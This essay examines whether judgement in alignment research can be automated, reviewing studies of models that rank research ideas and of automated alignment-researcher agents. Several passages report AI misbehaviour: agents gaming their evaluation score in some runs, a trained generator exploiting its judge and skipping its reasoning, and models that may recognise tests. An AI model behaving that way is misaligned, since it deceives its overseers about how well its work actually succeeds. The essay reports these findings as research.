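# Can research taste in AI alignment be automated, or only accelerated?

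## What research taste is, and what automating it would mean

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. They train models, test them for deception and other unwanted behaviour, study their inner workings, and try to work out which results will still hold for more capable systems. Like all research, this involves both labour (writing code, running experiments, analysing data) and decisions about which labour is worth doing. AI systems now do a large share of the labour. Whether they can also take over the decisions is a separate question, which researchers discuss as a question of research taste.

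Research taste is the judgement that guides open-ended research decisions when no available method gives the right answer. For example, a researcher can use a statistical test to check whether chance could explain the difference between two averages, but needs taste to decide whether that difference deserves another month of work.

Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, divided being a good researcher into taste and technique in the podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. Taste is the ability to pick good problems and good ways to attack them, while technique, or execution, includes skills such as programming and training models. Neel Nanda, who works in the same field, used "taste" more broadly to cover every ambiguous decision in a project. He divided it into strategic taste, which is judgement about which problem or direction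 is worth working on, and tactical taste, which is judgement about how to attack a chosen problem, including which experiment to run next and when to give up.

People learn to design experiments faster than they learn to choose problems, because the faults of a badly designed experiment often appear within days, while those of a badly chosen problem may take a year. Olah blamed this slow feedback for making taste the hardest skill to develop, since a researcher has to finish the whole project to learn whether it was a good choice. As a shortcut, he suggested writing down a list of problems and having a mentor rate each from one to ten. The same slow feedback leaves few finished examples for training a machine to choose problems.

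Other definitions would change what counts as automation. The Alignment Forum's *Research Taste* entry defines it as an intuition, and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly describes it as an intuitive sense of which ideas might work. By these definitions, a model that made excellent choices through long explicit reasoning would arguably have no taste. Nanda's broader definition includes explicit reasoning, and it suits a question about automation better because what matters is whether the choice is good. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, add the judgement of what to read.

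The distinction between strategic and tactical taste also seems to be real. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of one leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. The evidence is thin because it covers one scholar in one field, but it suggests that a machine could acquire one kind of taste well before the other.

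### Six decisions in one project

Research taste covers at least six decisions: choosing a problem, proposing approaches to it, ranking those approaches, choosing the next step as results come in, judging whether to trust a result, and deciding when to stop. These decisions alternate with execution, as an invented project can illustrate.

A team at an AI company has six months and a general worry about deception. It could study whether models hide their reasoning, or whether they behave better when they detect a test. It decides instead to study whether a model that tells the truth in a relaxed conversation still does so under pressure. This decision is strategic and purely a matter of choice, and it determines much of the project's potential value before anyone has written code.

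Next, the team members propose ideas. One suggests asking factual questions and having a simulated user get angry at the correct answer. Another suggests giving the model a job, preparing a product for launch, in which it must report a failed safety test to a manager who badly wants to go ahead. A third suggests training a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to flag statements that the model represents as false. Proposing ideas belongs with the choices, since the team can only rank what somebody has thought of. The team then ranks the ideas. The angry-user test is easy to run, but its results would be ambiguous, because a model that gives way may have changed its answer in good faith. The probe would need known lies to learn from, which the team lacks. The team therefore decides to try the launch scenario first, and execution begins. The team writes 200 variants,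 runs the model on each with and without the impatient manager, and counts how often the report omits the failed test.

The failed test goes missing in 12% of runs with pressure and 3% of runs without. The team could now add scenarios, try a second model, or look for a mundane explanation. Someone notices that the pressured prompts are much longer, and models sometimes drop facts from long prompts. The team therefore makes the tactical choice to run a control next, using prompts of equal length with padding in place of the pressure. Writing and running these prompts is execution. The failed test goes missing in 9% of runs with the padded prompts, so length alone would explain six of the nine percentage points.

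A three-point gap remains. Calculating its margin of error is execution. But the team also has to judge whether the gap reflects dishonesty, and whether it would appear outside an artificial scenario that the model may have recognised as a test. No formula settles how far to trust the result. A second batch of scenarios gives a similarly small gap. With two months left, the team has to decide whether to write up a modest result, switch to the probe or drop the subject. If itchooses the write-up, producing it is execution again.

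The team spent most of its hours on execution, which is typical. Owen (2024) talked to eight AI researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Their accounts suggested that forming hypotheses and planning are vital but quick, while coding and debugging take most of the time. A machine could therefore take over most of the hours of work in such a project while people still made all six decisions.

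But choice and execution are harder to separate than they look in the story. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI agent attacks a model to expose bad behaviour. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did, even though the task looks well specified. Similarly, in the honesty project, whoever writes the 200 variants also decides how impatient the manager sounds.

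### Where taste enters the research cycle

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) maps this work more systematically. It is named after the US government's database describing occupations task by task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, listed over sixty tasks from the work of frontier AI companies, grouped them into six phases, and rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). It split tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, more finely because people disagree about them. The two right-hand columns below apply the phases to the invented project.

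| Phase | What it covers | In the honesty project | Where taste enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to start, continue and fund | Picking honesty under pressure; stopping | Everywhere; mostly strategic taste |
| Design | Research ideas and specifications | The three ideas, their ranking, the length control | Everywhere; mostly tactical taste |
| Build | Code and datasets | The 200 variants | In small choices, such as wording |
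| Run | Training and test runs, hardware | Running the model | Rarely; for example, when to abort a run |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, outside work | Comparing 12%, 9% and 3% | In deciding which result to trust |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | The write-up | In deciding how strong a claim to make |

OpenAI has used these phases to sort the output of its researchers' coding agents. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agent output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of it. That fraction is weak evidence about who decides, because planning takes few words. Even if an agent chose every project in the company, nearly all its output would still be code. OpenAI also says directly that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which is more informative.

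### Three outcomes that look alike

Taste is automated when a machine makes the choices and the results are at least as good as when a skilled person makes them. A direct test would have a machine and skilled researchers choose separately, have the same workforce carry out both sets of choices on equal budgets, and compare the results. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, comes close to this design. The model under test acts as a Researcher that designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a fixed Coder agent implements the experiments, so that differences in coding skill are not mistaken for differences in taste. The best model needed less than half as much experimental compute as the human experts to reach the same score. But Sherburn set the problems in advance, so the result concerns tactical taste and not the choice of problem.

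Research is accelerated but not automated when people still make the choices and machines shorten the time from choice to result. Evidence of this would be a research group that finishes many more projects per person, but whose projects get worse as soon as people stop choosing them. Both observations are needed, because a rise in output would be just as likely if machines had taken over the choosing.

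Search replaces taste when a machine tries and scores so many options that choosing well beforehand matters little. Suppose attempts are independent and one in five of a skilled researcher's ideas works. Five attempts then give the researcher a 67% chance of at least one success. A machine whose ideas work one time in fifty needs about 55 attempts for the same chance, but if it can run them fast enough, it may still finish first. Anthropic raises this possibility in its account of automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments by themselves. It suggests that sheer volume might let AARs "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached. If search is replacing taste, the machine's lead should grow with the number of attempts and disappear when both sides get equally few.

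All of these could produce the same headline, that AI agents had outperformed human researchers. A company could also combine them, for example by letting its staff choose the problems and using an automated search to choose the experiments.

In the honesty project, automated taste would mean an agent that proposes the length control without being asked and stops at the right point. Acceleration would mean that the team makes the same decisions but gets results for its 200 variants within an hour. A search would test the three ideas along with hundreds of others and keep whichever produced the widest gap between pressured and relaxed runs. Because a search inherits any flaws in its score, this one would have favoured long prompts, the artefact that the team's control exposed.

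### Which tasks have a score

An outcome-gradable task is one whose success a program can score automatically. The term comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's AARs. Their agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), measured on test questions kept out of training:

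PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches after training on correct answers. The PGR is 0.5 if the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. Wen and colleagues note that most alignment research today has no such measure.

Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. One example is judging which of two safety research proposals is better. When Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to do this, their estimated agreement before discussing the proposals was only 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

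Hard-to-supervise tasks are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Fuzziness alone need not be a great obstacle. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people easily judge whether a picture contains a bus, though they would struggle to write down the rule. Asking more experts helps when their errors differ, but not when they share a blind spot. For alignment, Bowkis and colleagues develop the example of an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next model is not covertly pursuing goals of its own. Nobody can safely test this by putting a dangerous model in a position to do serious harm, so researchers rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins such as honesty tests, and must judge how much they can infer from them. They must also combine many results that may all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues also count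 steering a body of research and dividing resources between directions as hard-to-supervise tasks, and both are matters of strategic taste.

The honesty project contains all of these. A program can count how often the model omits the failed test. A fuzzy question is whether the impatient manager resembles the pressures a model faces in real use. A question that is hard to supervise is whether a much more capable model that passes every scenario is honest or has learned to recognise test scenarios.

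### Why the question matters now

AI agents are quickly taking over the execution of research. They now complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November and reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and expects that such a system could work on alignment too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but that people keep an advantage "for now" in choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends. The less effort execution takes, the more the outcome of research depends on these judgements. This is especially urgent for alignment because work on making models more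 capable usually has a benchmark to aim at, so machines may speed it up sooner than work on making them safe.

There are four competing views about automating research taste. The first is that taste is a skill like others that models have picked up, and that they can learn it from past choices and their results. The second is that large numbers of cheap experiments will make taste mostly unnecessary. The third, more conservative view is that people will keep choosing what to work on, and the gains will come from speeding up everything after that choice. The fourth is that alignment research shouldn't be delegated to machines at all, because nobody can reliably check whether a machine has made the field's central judgements well.

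## The view that models can learn taste from past choices and results

On the most optimistic view, research taste is an ordinary ability that models happen not to have yet. Anthropic suggested this in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*: taste may be "just another AI capability" that systems fail at for a time and then get good at. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Models have acquired qualitative abilities that they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny, working out what other people believe, and solving linguistic riddles.
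2. Research taste is an ability of the same kind.
3. Early measurements of models' research judgement are already rising.
4. Every ability that Anthropic can measure, including loosely defined ones such as code quality, has followed the same upward curve, and the curve has not bent.
5. So models may well acquire research taste too.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The evidence for the third is mainly a test of tactical taste, in which a researcher was about to take a detour and newer models suggested a better next step more often than older ones did. The evidence for the fourth is mostly about execution. For example, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but people set the goals and another copy of Claude judged success.

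The argument depends most on the second premise, which has the least support. People who get a joke can immediately check an explanation of it, but feedback on the choice of a research problem is slow. Anthropic concedes that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all current leading models. Anthropic considers this unlikely.

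Showing that training can improve taste would better support the second premise. Training needs a signal that marks one choice as better than another. People get this signal mostly from their own projects, but a model could learn from everyone's at once. Researchers have tried training models on citations, journal rankings, experimental results and one person's ratings, and a model learns something different from each.

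### Citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. The impact of a paper p is the sum of the new citations it can expect in each year after publication:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Their judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which has more citations, without having to estimate this sum. To train it, Tong and colleagues started from 2.1 million preprints and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same time. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely,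 with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, an open model, from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 unseen pairs. On papers from 2025, later than anything in the citation data, it reached 83.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the first test, and in computer science it scored 87.5%, compared with 83.5% for the trained Qwen model. GPT-5.4's training data may have included information about some of these papers, but the result still fits Anthropic's argument rather well, since a general model had learned most of this skill without being trained specifically for it.

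Some of the larger gains are less impressive than they look. A model got credit only if it chose the correct paper with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The smallest model rose from 5.3%, well below chance, to 61.9%, so part of its gain must come from learning not to favour a paper for its position.

An obvious objection is that citations reflect visibility. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) add that citations take years to accumulate, depend on the prestige of the journal and the authors' networks, and don't yet exist when someone is deciding whether to pursue an idea. Tong and colleagues tested part of this objection on two sets of paper pairs. In the first set, of 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and the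 same three months. In the second, of 245 pairs, the papers were on closely related topics. Training still improved both Qwen3 judges by 8 to 12 percentage points on these sets, so famous authors and fashionable topics cannot explain all of the gain.

The citation-trained judge also predicted which papers got more online attention, with 86.3% accuracy, and which got better reviews at a machine learning conference, with 88.5%. Tong and colleagues count both results as signs of general judgement, but a judge that had mainly learned to recognise which papers get noticed would also do well at predicting online attention. The review scores are better evidence, although that test used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings, which are the easiest to tell apart.

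A model trained on citations learns to predict which work other researchers will notice and build on. This has some value, since nobody can build on work that goes unnoticed. But if a whole field spends five years on a dead end, the papers that led it there will be among its most cited.

### Journal rankings

Gong and colleagues trained models on what they call institutional traces, the record of which journals published which work. Each training example was a short pitch giving the research question and theoretical framing of a published article, without its methods, results, authors or journal. The label was the journal's tier (exceptional, strong, fair or limited), which experts had assigned in eight social sciences. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a separate set of models for each field, meaning they trained existing models further on a narrow set of examples. The only objective was to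 make the correct label more probable. Each field needed only about 2,100 to 5,600 examples, and the main set of 24 models took about $80 in fees plus 72 hours on a single high-end chip.

Random guessing would score 25%. On articles published after June 2025, the best model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). Two leading general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, averaged 34.3% and 30.9%. In management, the best fine-tuned model scored 59.2%, while a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6% on the pitches where the vote was not tied. The fine-tuned models were more confident when they were right, and they averaged 94.6% on the 10% of pitches where they were most confident. Gong and colleagues propose using them to sort the clear cases and leaving the rest to human reviewers.

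But journals differ in their topics and in how their authors write, and a model could learn those differences without learning anything about quality. Gong and colleagues reply that models without fine-tuning stay near chance, even though their training data probably included plenty about which journals are prestigious. This reply is unconvincing, because such a model may not have learned which features of a pitch go with which tier, and fine-tuning would teach exactly that. Their experiment with shorter pitches is more informative. When they cut each management pitch to a brief statement of the idea, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The small model had apparently relied on framing and language much more than the large one.

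The general models could also rank ideas fairly well, better than their scores on the four-tier test suggest. When Gong and colleagues showed them two management pitches and asked which was better, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 76.0%, before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1 to 84.3%. On the four-tier test, six of eleven general models never used the lowest tier. Much of their failure there seems to come from leniency and not knowing where the field sets the boundaries between tiers.

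A model trained on journal rankings learns which questions editors and reviewers accept for the better journals. The label reflects a decision about an idea more directly than citations do, because it doesn't depend on what happened after publication. The training data still leave out ideas that researchers abandoned or never published, and the pitches come from finished articles, whose authors may have sharpened the question after seeing the results. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought. Standards also change. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent articles, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on newer ones, and it assigned the top tier about 50% too often.

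### Experimental results

Experimental results provide a training signal that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of an idea. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two ideas would work better. (This study is separate from the one on weak-to-strong supervision.) A typical example describes two methods of jailbreaking a model, or getting it to ignore its safety training, and the label records which method won on more benchmarks. Both methods come from the same paper, so that differences in experimental conditions matter less.

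Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge ended. The model was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% with the same tool but no fine-tuning. They also asked 25 language-processing researchers to predict the outcomes of 45 pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. The majority vote was right on 48.9% and the model on 64.4%, a difference of only seven pairs. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen in hindsight, raises the human score to 60.0%, two pairs behind the model.

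Researchers mostly publish new methods when they beat old ones, so a model might do well on this test by simply picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked the pairs in which the older idea had won, and the model did about as well on them. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make the model favour them either. The team also used a language model to suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. For 34, accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the shortcut would give the wrong answer. The model seems to favour complex and specialised ideas, but not enough to explain its overall accuracy.

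The most realistic test used unpublished ideas, about half of them written by an AI system. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The model predicted 21 of 33 outcomes correctly (63.6%). This result is encouraging but weak. Guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and because every pair compared a new idea with an existing baseline, a tendency to favor baselines might also have helped.

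Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, asked whether a much smaller model could learn the same skill. They collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks and trained Qwen3-8B to minimise

L = −log P(y | g, h_A, h_B)

where g is the research goal, h_A and h_B are the two ideas, and y is the one that scored higher. They also used reinforcement learning to train versions that reason in writing before they answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, again counting only those that stayed the same when the ideas changed places. The independent pairs are a test set that Wen and colleagues supplied.

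| Model | Language leaderboards | Leaderboards in other fields | Independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with reasoning | 25.3 | 12.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer directly | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1 | 46.0 | not tested |

The small model clearly beat GPT-5 on the kind of leaderboard it had trained on, but only roughly matched it in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties. Mule and colleagues stress that it beat the untrained GPT-4.1 on the independent pairs, but a fairer comparison is with the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which had reached 77% on pairs built in the same way. So some of what the small model learned carries over to new material, but much of its advantage was specific to the training set.

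These studies also bear on whether taste is an intuition, as some define it. Wen and colleagues got 77% by training on outcomes alone and only 48% by training on the model's own written reasoning. In management, Gong and colleagues got 40.3% from reinforcement learning with written reasoning, well below direct fine-tuning, and they conclude that this kind of judgement is easier to teach with examples than with explanations. But the citation judge does well with written reasoning, and in the table above, reasoning lowers accuracy on familiar leaderboards and raises it on unfamiliar material. Wen and colleagues suspect that training on reasoning did worse in their study simply because GPT-4.1 reasoned badly about these questions, so it could learn little from its own reasoning.

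Predicting outcomes is only useful if it leads to better research. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using an AI research agent that had 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 machine learning tasks. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate experiments, a language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. Foster and colleagues did not train this language model. It learned from past results only through its prompt, which contained earlier attempts and their scores. Its choices improved as the prompt included more of this history.

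On a scale where 1 is the best published result, the agent's average score rose from 0.684 with random choices to 0.711 with the tournament, and to 0.729 when the model could also run five-minute pilot experiments before choosing. Running every candidate in full and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so the version with pilots achieved about 70% of the possible gain. Both versions reached the random agent's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24. However, the improvement is statistically fragile. A guided run had about a 59% chance of beating an unguided one on the same task, with a confidence interval that only just excludes 50%.

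A model that learns from experimental results comes closest to learning which ideas are good, but only as measured by a benchmark that someone else chose. It can predict which of two jailbreaking methods will succeed more often, but leaderboards don't record whether jailbreaking is worth a year's work, which is a matter of strategic taste.

### Training a generator to please its judge

A model that ranks ideas can also serve as a reward model for training another model to propose them. It scores each proposal, and training makes high-scoring proposals more likely. The danger is that the second model learns to exploit the first one's mistakes. Mule and colleagues saw a simple case of this while training their forecaster. One version stopped writing out its reasoning but still received the reward for using the right format, and when they penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences.

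Tong and colleagues used their citation judge to train a model that generates research ideas. The generator reads a recent, highly cited paper and proposes eight follow-up ideas. The judge compares each idea with the other seven, and the idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. After training on 4,000 papers, the larger of two generators beat its original version in 81.5% of comparisons, according to a majority vote of three leading language models.

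This evaluation cannot rule out that the generator merely learned to produce ideas that language models prefer. The three models on the panel received the same instructions as the judge, which were to pick the idea that would get more citations, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. In defence of the panel, they report that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but nobody had optimised those papers to win such a comparison. In their control experiment, a generator trained with an ordinary language model as judge, which had learned nothing from citations, still won 73.0% of its comparisons. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against a language model of any kind, and the citation data added 8.5 percentage points.

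Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, built in more safeguards. They set out to learn the taste of one researcher at a time. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, written in response to 400 real research requests. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, and then trained a small generator, Qwen3-8B, to maximise

R = s − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇)

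Here s is the rating that the reward model predicts from a neutral rewrite of the idea, so that persuasive wording doesn't raise it. The seven penalties cover unfaithful claims about earlier work, lack of novelty, infeasibility, insignificance, incoherence, wrong format and excessive length. A second model, which has no information about the rater's taste, assesses the first five.

The safeguards mattered more than the learned taste when Gu and colleagues removed one component at a time and had one of the language-model raters compare the results with the full system's. The rater preferred the full system to a version without the taste reward in 51 of 76 cases, and to one without the five quality penalties in 69 of 76. The version without penalties was still guided by the learned taste, but had only format and length checks. Its poor results support the objection, though they also suggest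 that independent checks can contain the problem.

Unlike the citation study, this one asked the people whose taste it had modelled to judge the generated ideas. In a blind comparison, the two researchers preferred their own generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1 in 19 and 17 of 30 cases. If they had no real preference, a combined result at least as high as this 36 out of 60 would occur about one time in thirteen, and GPT-4.1 is an old model. The reward models did better, ordering pairs of ideas as their own researcher had in 77% and 80% of cases. Each also predicted the other researcher's preferences with about 75% accuracy, so most of what they learned was common to both people. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings were only 46% to 67% accurate on the same human preferences. They received their inputs in a slightly different form, which may explain some of the gap, but the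 result is a reason to distrust evaluations that replace researchers with language models.

### Few settled questions in alignment

Alignment research leaves some of these records, since its papers collect citations and some of its methods have benchmarks. Wen and colleagues, for example, included alignment among the five topics on which they compared their model with researchers. But the field's most important choices concern whether an approach will keep working on systems far more capable than today's. Nobody has built those systems, so there is no record of which directions proved right, and citation counts and early benchmark results are only proxies for that.

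Optimists could reply that taste learned elsewhere will transfer to alignment, and there is some evidence of transfer between fields. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on computer science papers alone, its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, though training on all fields raised it to 81.2%. The management models of Gong and colleagues did worse, averaging 32% to 38% in the other seven social sciences, where guessing gives 25%. In both studies, only the subject changed, not the meaning of the label. A model that moved from citations to alignment would also have to switch from predicting what researchers will like to predicting what is true of future systems.

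A model can learn taste by copying a trusted person's judgments, which requires no data on outcomes. Each researcher gave Gu and colleagues 2,000 ratings, and a senior alignment researcher could produce that many in a few weeks. A model trained on them could then sort through far more proposals than that person could read, but it would also reproduce the person's mistakes, which nobody can yet identify. Experienced safety researchers barely agree on which of two proposals is better, so deciding whom to copy would itself take strategic taste.

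## The view that many cheap experiments can replace taste

When an experiment costs a few dollars, trying every idea may be easier than working out which one is best. Anthropic suggested that sheer volume might make up for missing taste, based on an April 2026 experiment in which its AARs far outscored two human researchers. It added that AARs might even succeed in directions a researcher with good taste would have abandoned. Wen and colleagues, who ran the experiment, similarly wrote that if taste means only choosing directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether research needs taste or "just diversity".

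This view requires less of models than the claim that they can learn taste, because an agent with mediocre judgement can find the best of many ideas by testing them all. It mostly concerns tactical taste, because the agents need a problem and a way to score results before they can start.

### Nine agents and one score

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct answers, then trained a large model on the small model's predictions, including its mistakes. They also introduced a metric called performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the large model only matches the small one and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

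A student model could learn to copy its teacher's mistakes, but if it already has the relevant knowledge, as a large model may, flawed labels are enough to show it which task to perform. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when they also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

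Anthropic gave its agents this harder kind of task. The student model had 4 billion parameters and the teacher had half a billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000 in model fees and computing. Each agent proposed and tested its own ideas, submitted predictions for scoring as often as it liked, and shared findings and code with the others.

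The difference is large, but we can't tell how much of it came from running more experiments. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had several times as many working hours. The agents also used a form of tactical taste. Wen and colleagues prefer them to evolutionary search, which keeps and mutates the best-scoring ideas, because an agent can read the training logs, notice that a faulty setting caused a bad score, and run the idea again. The agents did worse when a fixed workflow restricted this kind of judgment.

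The best score may also overstate how well the method works, because unlimited submissions let the agents select among noisy results. Wen and colleagues therefore tried the two best methods on new tasks, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method scored 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging computer code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained ability, which was much lower for code.

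When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the model by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 apparently remains untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that they extracted the large model's preferences too crudely, but they also concede that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

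### Volume without variety

The agents did not supply all of their own variety. Before the main run, the researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. To find out whether this mattered, they also ran a team of nine without directions. They sorted the ideas of both teams into eleven families of methods and measured diversity by the Shannon entropy

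H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₁₁ log₂ p₁₁)

where each p is the share of agents working in that family. If all nine agents work in one family, H is 0 bits. If each works in a different one, H is about 3.2 bits.

The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few kinds of method, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still scored almost three times as high as the researchers, but well below the team with directions. Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, so some of the difference may be luck. If the difference is real, a few vague hints from people contributed a good deal to the headline result.

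### Ten alignment failures and thirty human ideas

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small model, ran each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score measures

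(trained model's result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

and the overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that fails to improve even one benchmark therefore scores zero. The evaluation also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

When Chen and colleagues tested the best-scoring methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, the methods improved on the untrained model on all ten problems. The methods selected for further testing also mostly worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and in Petri, an audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the responses. In both the April and August studies, agents gamed the score in some runs, which the researchers excluded.

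To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test or revise it. On all seven problems, the best of roughly 150 machine methods beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

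This comparison puts the human ideas at a disadvantage, because a single badly chosen setting can reduce a method's score to zero, and the agents could correct such mistakes while the researchers could not. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to take the lead. So they were behind after a few attempts and ahead after many, as one would expect if search were replacing taste, though they were also learning from one attempt to the next. Chen and colleagues read the result as evidence that agents can supply a larger number of promising methods than people can, rather than as a direct contest.

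They also tested whether a human idea makes a better starting point. In 30 new runs, the agents first had to implement one researcher's idea faithfully, and could then improve or replace it. These runs did no better than 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction.

The study also provides some evidence that such methods can work on larger systems. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence than a score on a new test would be.

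### Why directions helped in April and human ideas did not in August

The simplest explanation is that the April directions made the agents' ideas more varied and the August ones did not. In the main August comparison, all five agents in a team received the same human idea. Chen and colleagues also gave five agents five different ideas for preventing jailbreaks, in seven separate runs, and this didn't help either. Those teams started with a diversity of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, diversity was around 0.4 bits for every kind of team, roughly equivalent to 92% of methods belonging to one family and the rest to another.

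The human ideas were also much more specific than the April directions. While developing the April system, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with these than with vague directions. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted effort they could have redirected after the first bad results.

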